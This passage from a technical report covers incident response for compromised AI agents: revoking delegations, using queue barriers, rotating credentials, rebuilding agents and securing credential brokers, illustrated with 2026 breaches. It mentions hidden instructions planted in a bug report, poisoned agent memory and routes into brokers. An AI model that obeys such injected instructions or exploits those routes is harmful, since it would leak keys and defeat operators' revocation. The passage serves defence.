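The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph and compared ways of withdrawing 1,960 delegations. In 320 of these cases, the receiving agent had another valid parent. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation wrongly cut off the shared agent in all 320, while VERA kept it running each time. In all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed the boundary of one organisation's systems, a cascade that stopped at that boundary left at least one agent with access it should have lost.

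VERA's perfect score is expected, since the researchers used its own rule to define the right answer. The comparison with simpler methods is more useful: revoking the whole subtree matched that rule for only 35.7% of the withdrawals. The workflows were controlled examples, but shared components also seem common in practice. Of the 47 workflow graphs the researchers extracted from 28 outside applications, 31 had a component with more than one parent.

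When an operator revokes several delegations at once, the software should remove all of them before looking for surviving paths. Suppose the operator withdraws both parents' delegations to the testing agent. If the software checks each withdrawal separately against the original network, it finds each time that the other parent still authorises the agent, so it revokes nobody. In random networks, this mistake missed at least one agent that should have been revoked in about 21% of nearly 40,000 trials.

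VERA can identify which agents still have permission, but not which ones the attacker has influenced. If the maintenance agent passed hidden instructions to the testing agent, permission from the release agent doesn't make the testing agent safe. The operator should suspend the testing agent, check what it received and did, and then let it resume only its work for the release agent. If the maintenance agent lost its access for an ordinary reason, such as the end of a project, the testing agent can keep running.

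| Method | When a descendant loses access | Agents with two parents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central record | At the next call, if the broker checks all ancestors | Works if the record lists every parent | Enforcement points must reach the record |
| Heartbeats | Within 40 seconds at the recommended settings, plus clock error | Not covered, since each agent has one parent | An attacker may control the parent's signing |
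| VERA | When enforcement points receive the revocation | Keeps agents that have another valid path | Needs a complete network and a separate delivery system |
| OAuth draft | Not specified | No rule | Unfinished and expired |

For an operator with one broker, the best combination is a central record that lists every parent and VERA's rule for choosing whom to revoke. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents in the researchers' tests. VERA's signed proofs took almost half a second to check at that size, but they matter mainly when organisations don't trust each other's records.

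### A queued message that completes a reservation

Even a correct cascade can miss work that no longer depends on any revoked token. Zhu and Wang give a counterexample with a worker program that serves two independent sources of authority, A and B. Suppose an agent acting under A reserves goods at a supplier and queues a message telling the worker to complete the purchase. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its process has exited. All three steps succeed, but the worker later reads the message and completes the purchase with its own valid credentials.

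Removing the worker would stop the purchase, but also the work that B authorised. Leaving it alone lets the purchase through. Zhu and Wang instead aim for root-scoped quiescence, a state in which the authority that came from A can't cause any new protected action, while B's work continues. A root is an original source of authority, and the procedure for retiring one has four main parts:

1. A central ledger retires A's current authority, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
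2. Every service that carries out protected actions puts up a barrier and refuses later actions that depend on the retired authority.
3. The operator accounts for each action that a service accepted before its barrier, and for each message still travelling between services.
4. The worker may continue a task only if B's authority is sufficient for it and the system makes a new authorisation decision. Relabelling the task isn't enough.

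The researchers tested the procedure on 17 cases, which include the cancellation trials described earlier:

| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The late action took effect |
| Authority retired, but no barrier at the service | 1 | Incomplete, because the late action took effect |
| Authority retired and barrier in place | 2 | Complete, with the late action refused |
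| Restart, or a process with outdated information | 2 | Complete, with the late action refused |
| Work moved to another valid authority | 1 | Complete |
| Actions accepted before the barrier, all accounted for | 1 | Complete |
| Missing barrier or a service that supplies no evidence | 2 | Unknown |
| Unfinished work or a message in transit | 2 | Incomplete |
| Repeated and altered requests for the final certificate | 1 | Exact repeat accepted, altered requests refused |
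| Invalid changes to permissions or message records | 3 | Refused |

All 17 results matched the researchers' predictions. Six were complete, three were incomplete, two were unknown, and six tested other behaviour. A separately written checker gave the same results and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records. This is good evidence that the prototype follows its rules. The researchers chose the cases themselves and used no real queue, supplier or cloud service, so the results don't show how well the procedure would work in a company.

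The guarantee also assumes that the operator has registered every path through which the old authority could act. If an attacker created a webhook on a service missing from the register, the system could report a complete revocation while the webhook still worked. Zhu and Wang also prove that a service which can neither list nor block its pending work must remain "unknown", because from outside it looks the same whether or not it holds a delayed action.

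Few operators will build the whole system, but the rest can still fix the queue. Each message should carry the name of the agent that sent it and the source of its authority. Before completing the work, the worker should check with the broker that this authority is still valid. The broker's usual check would miss the revocation because it covers the worker's own token, which nobody has revoked. If existing messages lack this information, the responder can pause the queue and match them to the broker's log by time, but this delays everyone else's work.

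### When to rotate the downstream credentials

A broker saves the operator from rotating downstream credentials only if the attacker never obtained them and couldn't replace them. The investigation has to rule out four situations:

| What the responder finds | What to rotate |
|---|---|
| A secret appeared in a reply, a log or the agent's memory | That secret and any others in the same text |
| The agent had a route around the broker | Every credential that the agent could have read or used on that route |
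| The agent could create credentials at a service | The credentials it created, after deleting any that nobody needs, and the downstream key too if the service can't list them all or the agent could read or change that key |
| An attacker may have reached the broker | Every credential in the broker |
| None of these, with complete logs | Nothing |

If the broker didn't record replies and a service is known to repeat login headers, the responder should assume that the key leaked, because missing logs don't show that it stayed secret. Rotating a key unnecessarily takes perhaps half an hour, while a leaked key can work for months.

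The old key may also keep working after rotation, for up to about 23 minutes in Leon's tests of Google keys. Leon also cites Eduard Agavriloae's finding that AWS accepted deleted access keys for 4 seconds, long enough for an attacker to create new credentials with them. The responder should therefore search again for new credentials once the delay has passed.

Google's console makes that search harder. It groups requests made with any deleted key under one label, "apikey:UNKNOWN", so the responder can't tell an attacker from a forgotten program with an old key. It also has a button for restoring deleted keys, which an attacker with administrative access could use. GitHub's records are more useful. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, the user's security log may show an "oauth_authorization.destroy" event when a token expires or someone revokes it, which helps establish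 when access ended.

### Restoring the agent

The operator should remove the cause of the compromise before restarting the agent. In the invented incident, that means keeping a copy of the bug report as evidence and hiding the original from every agent. Otherwise, the rebuilt agent could read the same instructions again. If the attacker came in through a malicious plug-in or a stolen password, the operator has to remove the plug-in or change the password.

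The next step is to clear anything the attacker altered in the agent's memory and configuration. Many agents save notes between tasks, and a hidden instruction in those notes can take effect weeks later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change themselves through use, recommends checking summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, skills, permissions and saved plans as well as the original memory. Deleting a malicious note won't help if the agent has already copied the instruction into a summary.

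The survey advises isolating the affected material and recording where it spread before deleting it, so that the clean-up doesn't destroy the evidence. This procedure is an inference from studies of poisoned memory, and the survey cites no test of it as a whole. The simplest approach is to restore the maintenance agent's memory and settings from a copy made before 14:00, and to review anything newer before adding it back. The two other agents that read the bug report need the same check, even though their logs showed no unusual calls.

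Restoring an agent's earlier software must not restore the authority it had. In Zhu and Wang's design for self-modifying agents, a restored version counts as a new agent even if its code is identical to the old one's. It needs a new authorisation and does not get back any budget the old version used. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, similarly treats lifting a suspension and issuing a new credential as separate steps. After a real compromise, the agent should return under a new identity.

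A revoked agent can also keep its registration and its place on other systems' lists of trusted users. South recommends removing it from those lists and transferring or shutting down anything it owns. Surapani and colleagues mark such an agent as "retired" but keep its records, which investigators may still need.

The new identity should start with fewer permissions than the old one. The maintenance agent might spend its first week reading the repository and proposing changes, without access to customer records or mail. Its owner can add each permission back when a task needs it. Surapani and colleagues also recommend a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool or starts delegating to another agent, or when a tool's description changes.

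During this period, the broker should raise an alert if anyone uses the old token, and the services should do the same for any keys the responder deleted. These credentials have no legitimate use, so an attempt probably means the attacker still has a copy or the responder missed a program that still uses them. The monitoring should last longer than the longest interval between scheduled jobs. If the company runs some jobs monthly, the responder can't tell from a week without alerts whether the attacker added a job to run on the first of the month.

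## Planning for compromise or failure of the broker

A broker reduces the damage from one compromised agent, but the main objection to it is that it gathers every downstream credential in one place. An attacker who breaks into it may get the keys used by all 20 agents in the earlier example. Revoking the agents' tokens won't help, because the attacker can use the keys directly at the services. The operator then has to replace every key, which is the job the broker was meant to avoid. Hartman lists 11 threats to a broker and rates only this one as critical.

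### Four ways into a broker

The credential store is the obvious target. Encrypting it protects the keys if a disk is stolen, but the broker has to decrypt keys to use them, so an attacker who controls the broker can decrypt them too. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, an attacker moved through several systems at Railway, a hosting company, then obtained and decrypted secrets belonging to as many as 100,000 customer workspaces, or 1.85% of the total.

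An attacker who takes over the policy engine, which decides what each agent may do, doesn't necessarily learn any keys but can approve any request. If a downstream key can create other keys, the attacker can have the broker use it to create some. The operator then has to do the same search, and possibly the same rotation, as after an agent compromise, but at every service where the broker's key could create others.

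An attacker with the broker's administrator account can add their own server to a key's approved destinations, and the broker will send the key there. They can also issue new agent tokens and lift suspensions. Sometimes they don't have to steal the password because the default still works. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attackers' playbook that lists default administrator credentials, including the default master key for LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for AI models.

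The fourth way in is through the broker's software. If an attacker slips malicious code into an update and the operator installs it, the code can copy each key as the broker uses it.

An operator should assume that an intruder has copied the broker's whole credential store before anyone responds, because the theft can be very quick. In one case that Microsoft investigated, an AI agent took five minutes to go from scanning public code for secrets to taking data out of Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets, according to The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026).

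### LiteLLM, March 2026

Companies run LiteLLM's gateway between their software and AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The gateway stores the companies' keys for those providers and makes the calls, so it is a broker for AI models. Many developers also install LiteLLM as a code library on machines that don't run the gateway.

On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. The attack followed from the incomplete rotation at Aqua Security described earlier, which let an attacker alter the Trivy security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. Every build step shared one environment, which also held long-lived keys for publishing releases. Dholakia and Jaff believe the altered scanner read those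 keys and the attacker used them to publish the malicious versions.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched each machine for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent them to the attacker. LiteLLM advised anyone who had run either version to rotate every credential on the machine.

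Estimates of the damage measure different things. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, also reports 434,000 affected software pipelines. Hartman's draft estimates that about 500,000 corporate identities were affected.

In the LiteLLM attack, the malicious code was inside the broker only at companies that ran the gateway itself from a malicious version. Hartman's argument that the attack succeeded because LiteLLM concentrated long-lived credentials in one place applies fully only to those companies. Customers who ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official image, which pinned the versions of its components, were unaffected, as were users of the hosted service. The malicious code took whatever it found on a machine, so many victims probably lost keys scattered across developers' computers and build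 servers, where a broker would have kept them from being stored.

### OpenCode Console, October 2026

OpenCode makes a coding agent. Its optional online service, Console, was a broker. Teams saved their AI provider keys there, and Console made the calls, so team members never saw the keys. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an intruder reached an old system on the night of 16 October. The next morning OpenCode emailed the 1.4% of Console users whose keys might have been exposed.

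Console's own controls couldn't contain the damage, because deleting a key from Console left it working at the provider, and Console's spending limits applied only to calls that passed through Console. Users had to revoke each key at the provider and then update every program that used it. Some reported unauthorised charges, from $168 on one key to $1,700 in total for one person.

Anthropic and Google blocked keys they believed were exposed, and OpenAI arranged refunds, according to InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. This help shortened the response and was possible because a few large companies had issued the keys. An operator whose broker holds keys for eight unrelated services can't count on the same help.

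*OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenCode said it had been shutting down the old system. If the company had replaced every key when it moved to a new system, the old one would have held only keys that no longer worked.

Railway disclosed its breach on 21 October. It stored keys and handed them to customers' programs, which called the services themselves, so it was not a broker. The thieves ran up about $740,000 in unauthorised AI use, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Bot Mutiny's *Railway Says Hackers May Have Decrypted Customer Secrets* (2026) reports that Railway advised all its users to replace every stored secret, but had paused deployments, so users could not release new versions of their programs. A customer could still stop a thief by disabling a key at the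 provider, but the customer's own program might then fail until deployments resumed.

### Chainalysis, November 2026

On 30 October Chainalysis (2026), which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency payments, announced that it had found no evidence of access to login credentials or session tokens. Five days later it reported that an attacker had obtained password hashes and "live tokens" for all users. Chainalysis was not a broker, and the tokens were for its own users' accounts. *Chainalysis warns all users hit in cyber breach involving ‘agentic’ techniques* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company didn't explain what the live tokens were, so it is unclear what a thief could do with them.

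Chainalysis told every user to reset their password and rotate API keys where appropriate, but users could not do so immediately because it had taken its login page offline after noticing abnormal activity. The company planned to restore some services first to customers who supplied a list of trusted network addresses.

A broker keeps a record of its agents' tokens, which is useless to a thief if it contains only hashes. If the record contains usable tokens but the thief didn't get the downstream keys, the operator can revoke all the agent tokens at the broker without replacing the downstream keys.

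| System | What it did | What the attacker took or may have taken | What had to be replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Supplied broker software that many people also used as a library | Any credentials on machines running the malicious versions | Every credential on those machines |
| OpenCode Console | Acted as a broker | Keys for AI providers | The keys, at each provider |
| Railway | Stored keys for customers' programs | Decrypted secrets | Every stored secret |
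| Chainalysis | Held login data for its own service | Password hashes and live tokens | Passwords and API keys for Chainalysis |

### When the added risk cancels the benefit

A broker is worth having, by this measure, if the exposure it prevents in agent incidents is greater than the exposure it adds when someone breaks into it. The two are equal at this yearly probability of a broker compromise:

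Break-even probability = (agent compromises per year × service-hours saved each time) / service-hours lost in a broker compromise

In the earlier example, the broker saves 18 service-hours per agent compromise. If one agent compromise happens each year and a broker compromise would lose 600 service-hours, the broker breaks even when its yearly chance of being compromised is 18 / 600, or 3%. The company would lose 600 service-hours if it took about three days to notice the theft of all 8 keys and then rotated them by hand (8 × 72.75 + 18 = 600).

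| Change to the example | Saved per year | Cost of a broker compromise | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 h | 600 h | 3% |
| Four agent compromises a year | 72 h | 600 h | 12% |
| One agent compromise every five years | 3.6 h | 600 h | 0.6% |
| Operator notices the broker compromise within 8 hours | 18 h | 82 h | 22% |
| Operator notices it after 30 days | 18 h | 5,778 h | 0.3% |
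| Rotations sometimes miss a key, as estimated earlier | 87 h | 669 h | 13% |
| Alternative is separate keys that staff disable by hand | 1.2 h | 600 h | 0.2% |

*Hours are service-hours.*

The case for a broker is weakest in the last row. For a company that already gives each agent its own keys and can disable them quickly, even a 1-in-500 yearly chance of a broker compromise cancels the gain in speed.

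Nobody can estimate the actual probability from the cases above, because there is no count of the brokers that attackers failed to enter. The calculation should include only the risk that the broker adds, and a company that already keeps its keys in one central store faces much of this risk without a broker. On the other hand, the formula treats one loss of 600 service-hours as no worse than 33 losses of 18 service-hours each. A company that could survive many small incidents but not one large one should require a lower probability than the table gives.

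### Separating approval from release

Hartman's draft divides the broker into two components. The first checks the agent's identity and the policy, then signs an approval, but can't read any key. The second can't approve anything itself and accepts only signed approvals, after which it fetches the key from the store and either makes the call or issues a temporary token. An attacker who takes over the first component can approve harmful calls but can't copy the keys, and the operator can stop those calls by closing the broker.

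The second component remains dangerous because it has to handle real keys. Hartman recommends erasing each key from memory immediately after use and running the component on a machine with no command shell and few network connections. Erasing keys protects the ones not in use, but a busy proxy uses its keys constantly, so an attacker who stays inside it for a day could collect every key the agents needed that day.

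That attacker might also ask the store for the remaining keys. The operator can make this harder by having the store check the signed approval itself before it releases a key. The draft gives reasons for the split design but no test results.

### Splitting brokers by sensitivity

An operator can also run two brokers, one for the most harmful credentials and one for the rest. This limits the harm from the worst single compromise, but the effect on the average loss depends on how well each broker is protected. Suppose misuse of the customer database credential would do 10 points of harm, and misuse of the credential for each of the other 7 services would do 1 point. Compromising a single broker that holds all 8 credentials would put 17 points at risk, while compromising one of two brokers would put at most 10 at risk.

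If each broker has a 3% yearly chance of compromise, though, the expected loss is 0.51 points whether there is one broker or two, and splitting raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 3% to 5.9%. The split lowers the expected loss only if the broker with the database key is harder to compromise. It can be, because it serves fewer agents and needs fewer features.

The brokers also need separate software and administrator accounts, because a malicious update to shared software or the theft of a shared account would affect both. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) describes a breach that apparently stayed within one system. WorkOS sells login services to other companies. An attacker got into a tool used by its sales staff and read customer contacts and summaries of conversations, but the company found no evidence of access to its production services. The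 investigation was still under way, and Chainalysis's first statement shows how quickly a finding of "no evidence" can change.

With two brokers, an operator has to revoke an agent in two places, unless both brokers check one shared record of agents' status. An attacker who controls that record could reactivate revoked agents, but couldn't read the keys in either broker.

### Making stolen keys less useful

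Ideally, the broker stores no downstream credentials. Hartman recommends workload identity federation, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google support for their clouds. With this method, the broker's machine proves its identity to the cloud service and receives a temporary credential, so there is no permanent key to steal. But an attacker who still controls the broker can keep requesting new credentials, so the operator also has to remove the machine's permission at the service.

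Temporary credentials add little protection if the broker uses a permanent key to obtain them, because the thief will take the permanent key. Some services also don't offer them. If the broker must hold a permanent key, the operator can sometimes restrict it to the broker's network address so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. A spending limit set at the provider still works after a theft, unlike the limits in OpenCode Console.

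### Protecting administrators and updates

The most dangerous changes to the broker should require two people, as should restoring an agent after an incident. These changes include exporting a key, adding an approved destination, issuing a token for a new agent and turning off the log. Each administrator should log in with a physical security key, and the operator should replace every default password before connecting the broker to a network. An attacker who has taken over the machine the broker runs on can bypass these rules, because they apply only to changes made through the broker's controls.

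The log should therefore be on a separate system that the broker can add to but not edit. Hartman suggests that each entry include a hash of the previous one, so that removing or changing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. An attacker who controls the broker can still send false entries or none, so the services' own logs are also needed as a check.

LiteLLM has begun pinning its build system's components to exact versions and plans to wait before adopting new ones. By LiteLLM's account, PyPI blocked the malicious versions within about 40 minutes, so waiting a day before updating would have protected an operator from them. Waiting also delays urgent repairs, so the operator needs a faster way to install updates that fix a known weakness in the broker.

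### A rehearsed mass rotation

The operator should keep three things outside the broker: the plan, a list of every downstream credential, and a way to log in to each service. Railway's and Chainalysis's customers learned that they needed to replace credentials when they couldn't finish replacing them. If staff log in to the services through the broker, they will have the same problem.

1. Disconnect the broker from the network, and save its disk and logs.
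2. Disable the old downstream credentials at the services, starting with the most harmful.
3. Search each service for anything the attacker created with them.
4. Build a new broker on a clean machine from a version known to be safe, with new administrator credentials and signing keys.
5. Create new downstream credentials and store them only in the new broker.
6. Give each agent a new token, and restart the most important agents first.

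In Poireault's summary, the security company Safeguard instead advised OpenCode's users to create replacement keys before revoking the old ones. This keeps a customer's programs running, but the thief can use the stolen keys until they are revoked. Once the broker is offline, its agents have stopped anyway, so the operator has little reason to delay revoking a key unless something else, such as the nightly backup job, also uses it.

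The broker makes the later steps easier. In the 20-agent example, the operator puts 8 new keys in one place and issues 20 tokens, a total of 28 updates. If every agent held its own copy of the keys, the operator would have to make 160 updates.

Early estimates of a breach's reach are an unreliable guide to how many credentials to rotate. Chainalysis's early estimate was too low. Railway warned everyone on the first day, but at most 1.85% of workspaces were affected, so most of its customers' rotations were probably unnecessary. For a single company with 8 keys, an unnecessary rotation takes only a few hours, so it makes sense to rotate everything at once.

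A fast plan helps little unless the operator notices the breach quickly. Rotating all 8 keys with software in 5 minutes, instead of by hand in 4 hours, raises the break-even probability in the first row of the table from 3% to 3.1%. If the operator notices within 8 hours, the same change raises it from 22% to 28%. The operator can rehearse by replacing one key each week and timing it, which covers all 8 keys in two months. The operator can also rebuild the whole broker on test systems once a year.

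### Refusing calls or accepting cached approvals

A broker can also just stop working, and then every agent that depends on it stops too. Hartman's draft sets a rule for each part that might fail:

| What is unavailable | Rule in Hartman's draft | Could calls continue under another rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Refuse requests | Yes, with cached approvals |
| Key store or the component that releases keys | Refuse requests | No, because there is no key to use |
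| Log | Refuse requests | Yes, without a record |
| Human approval | Allow routine requests and refuse the rest | Yes, without a reviewer |
| Agent identity service | Start no new sessions, but let existing ones run until they expire, normally within an hour | Yes, but the broker couldn't verify new agents |

When the broker can't check whether a token is still valid, the operator must choose, as with Legant's denylist, between refusing every call and accepting cached approvals, which risks letting a revoked agent through. The maximum age the broker accepts for a cached approval limits both the benefit and the risk. With a 30-minute maximum, agents can work through a half-hour outage, but an attacker with access to 8 services can gain another 4 service-hours.

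An attacker who is about to lose access has a reason to cause an outage, which makes cached approvals riskier than they would be if outages happened at random. Random outages would rarely coincide with a compromise, and cached approvals would usually be the better choice. Suppose refusing an agent's calls for half an hour costs $200, and in 1 outage out of 1,000 an attacker controls that agent and has cut the connection to keep the agent working. Accepting cached approvals is then cheaper on average only if the agent could do less than about $200,000 of harm in that time. During a known attack, the chance might be 1 in 10, which would lower the limit to about $2,000.

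The 1-in-1,000 figure is a guess, but the calculation supports different rules for different actions. The broker can accept cached approvals for reading public data and refuse payments and deletions. It should refuse everything if the outage begins during an incident.

With token minting, agents call the services directly but still need the broker for new tokens. If tokens last 60 seconds, agents stop within a minute of the broker failing, although Hartman doesn't count the minting broker as a single point of failure in the comparison. Longer-lived tokens would let agents keep working through the outage, but would make revocation slower.

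Hartman warns that pressure to restore service leads people to create undocumented ways around the broker, which could include copying a real key back to an agent's machine. The draft instead provides emergency access that two people must authorise. This access skips the policy engine, ends after 30 minutes by default and requires a review afterwards. Every call must still be logged, so emergency access doesn't work when the log is down, nor does it work when the key store is down.

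### Replicas and revocation delay

Running several copies of the broker makes outages rarer. If a single copy works 99% of the time, agents lose access for about 88 hours a year. With three such copies, any of which can handle a call, agents lose access for about 32 seconds a year if the copies fail independently. In practice, copies often fail together because they share a database, a network or a faulty update, so the actual downtime will be longer.

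The extra copies can also slow revocation if each keeps its own record of token status, because a revocation is complete only when every copy that agents can reach has recorded it. As in the experiment with stale gateways, an attacker needs only one copy that missed the update. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being cut off from updates while agents can still reach it, a revocation misses at least one of three copies about 3% of the time, and at least one of ten copies nearly 10% of the time.

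An operator can avoid this by requiring two of the three copies to agree. A revocation succeeds once two copies have stored it, and a call goes through only if two copies respond and neither has a recorded revocation. Any two copies include at least one that stored the revocation, so the broker refuses calls made with a revoked token. With the same 99% figure, at least two copies are down for about 2.6 hours a year, and the broker refuses all calls during that time. Each call also takes slightly longer because the copies have to communicate.

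For agents that can move money or delete data, losing 2.6 hours of work a year is reasonable if it ensures that every copy receives each revocation. Agents that only read public data can use any available copy, with a short age limit on its records.
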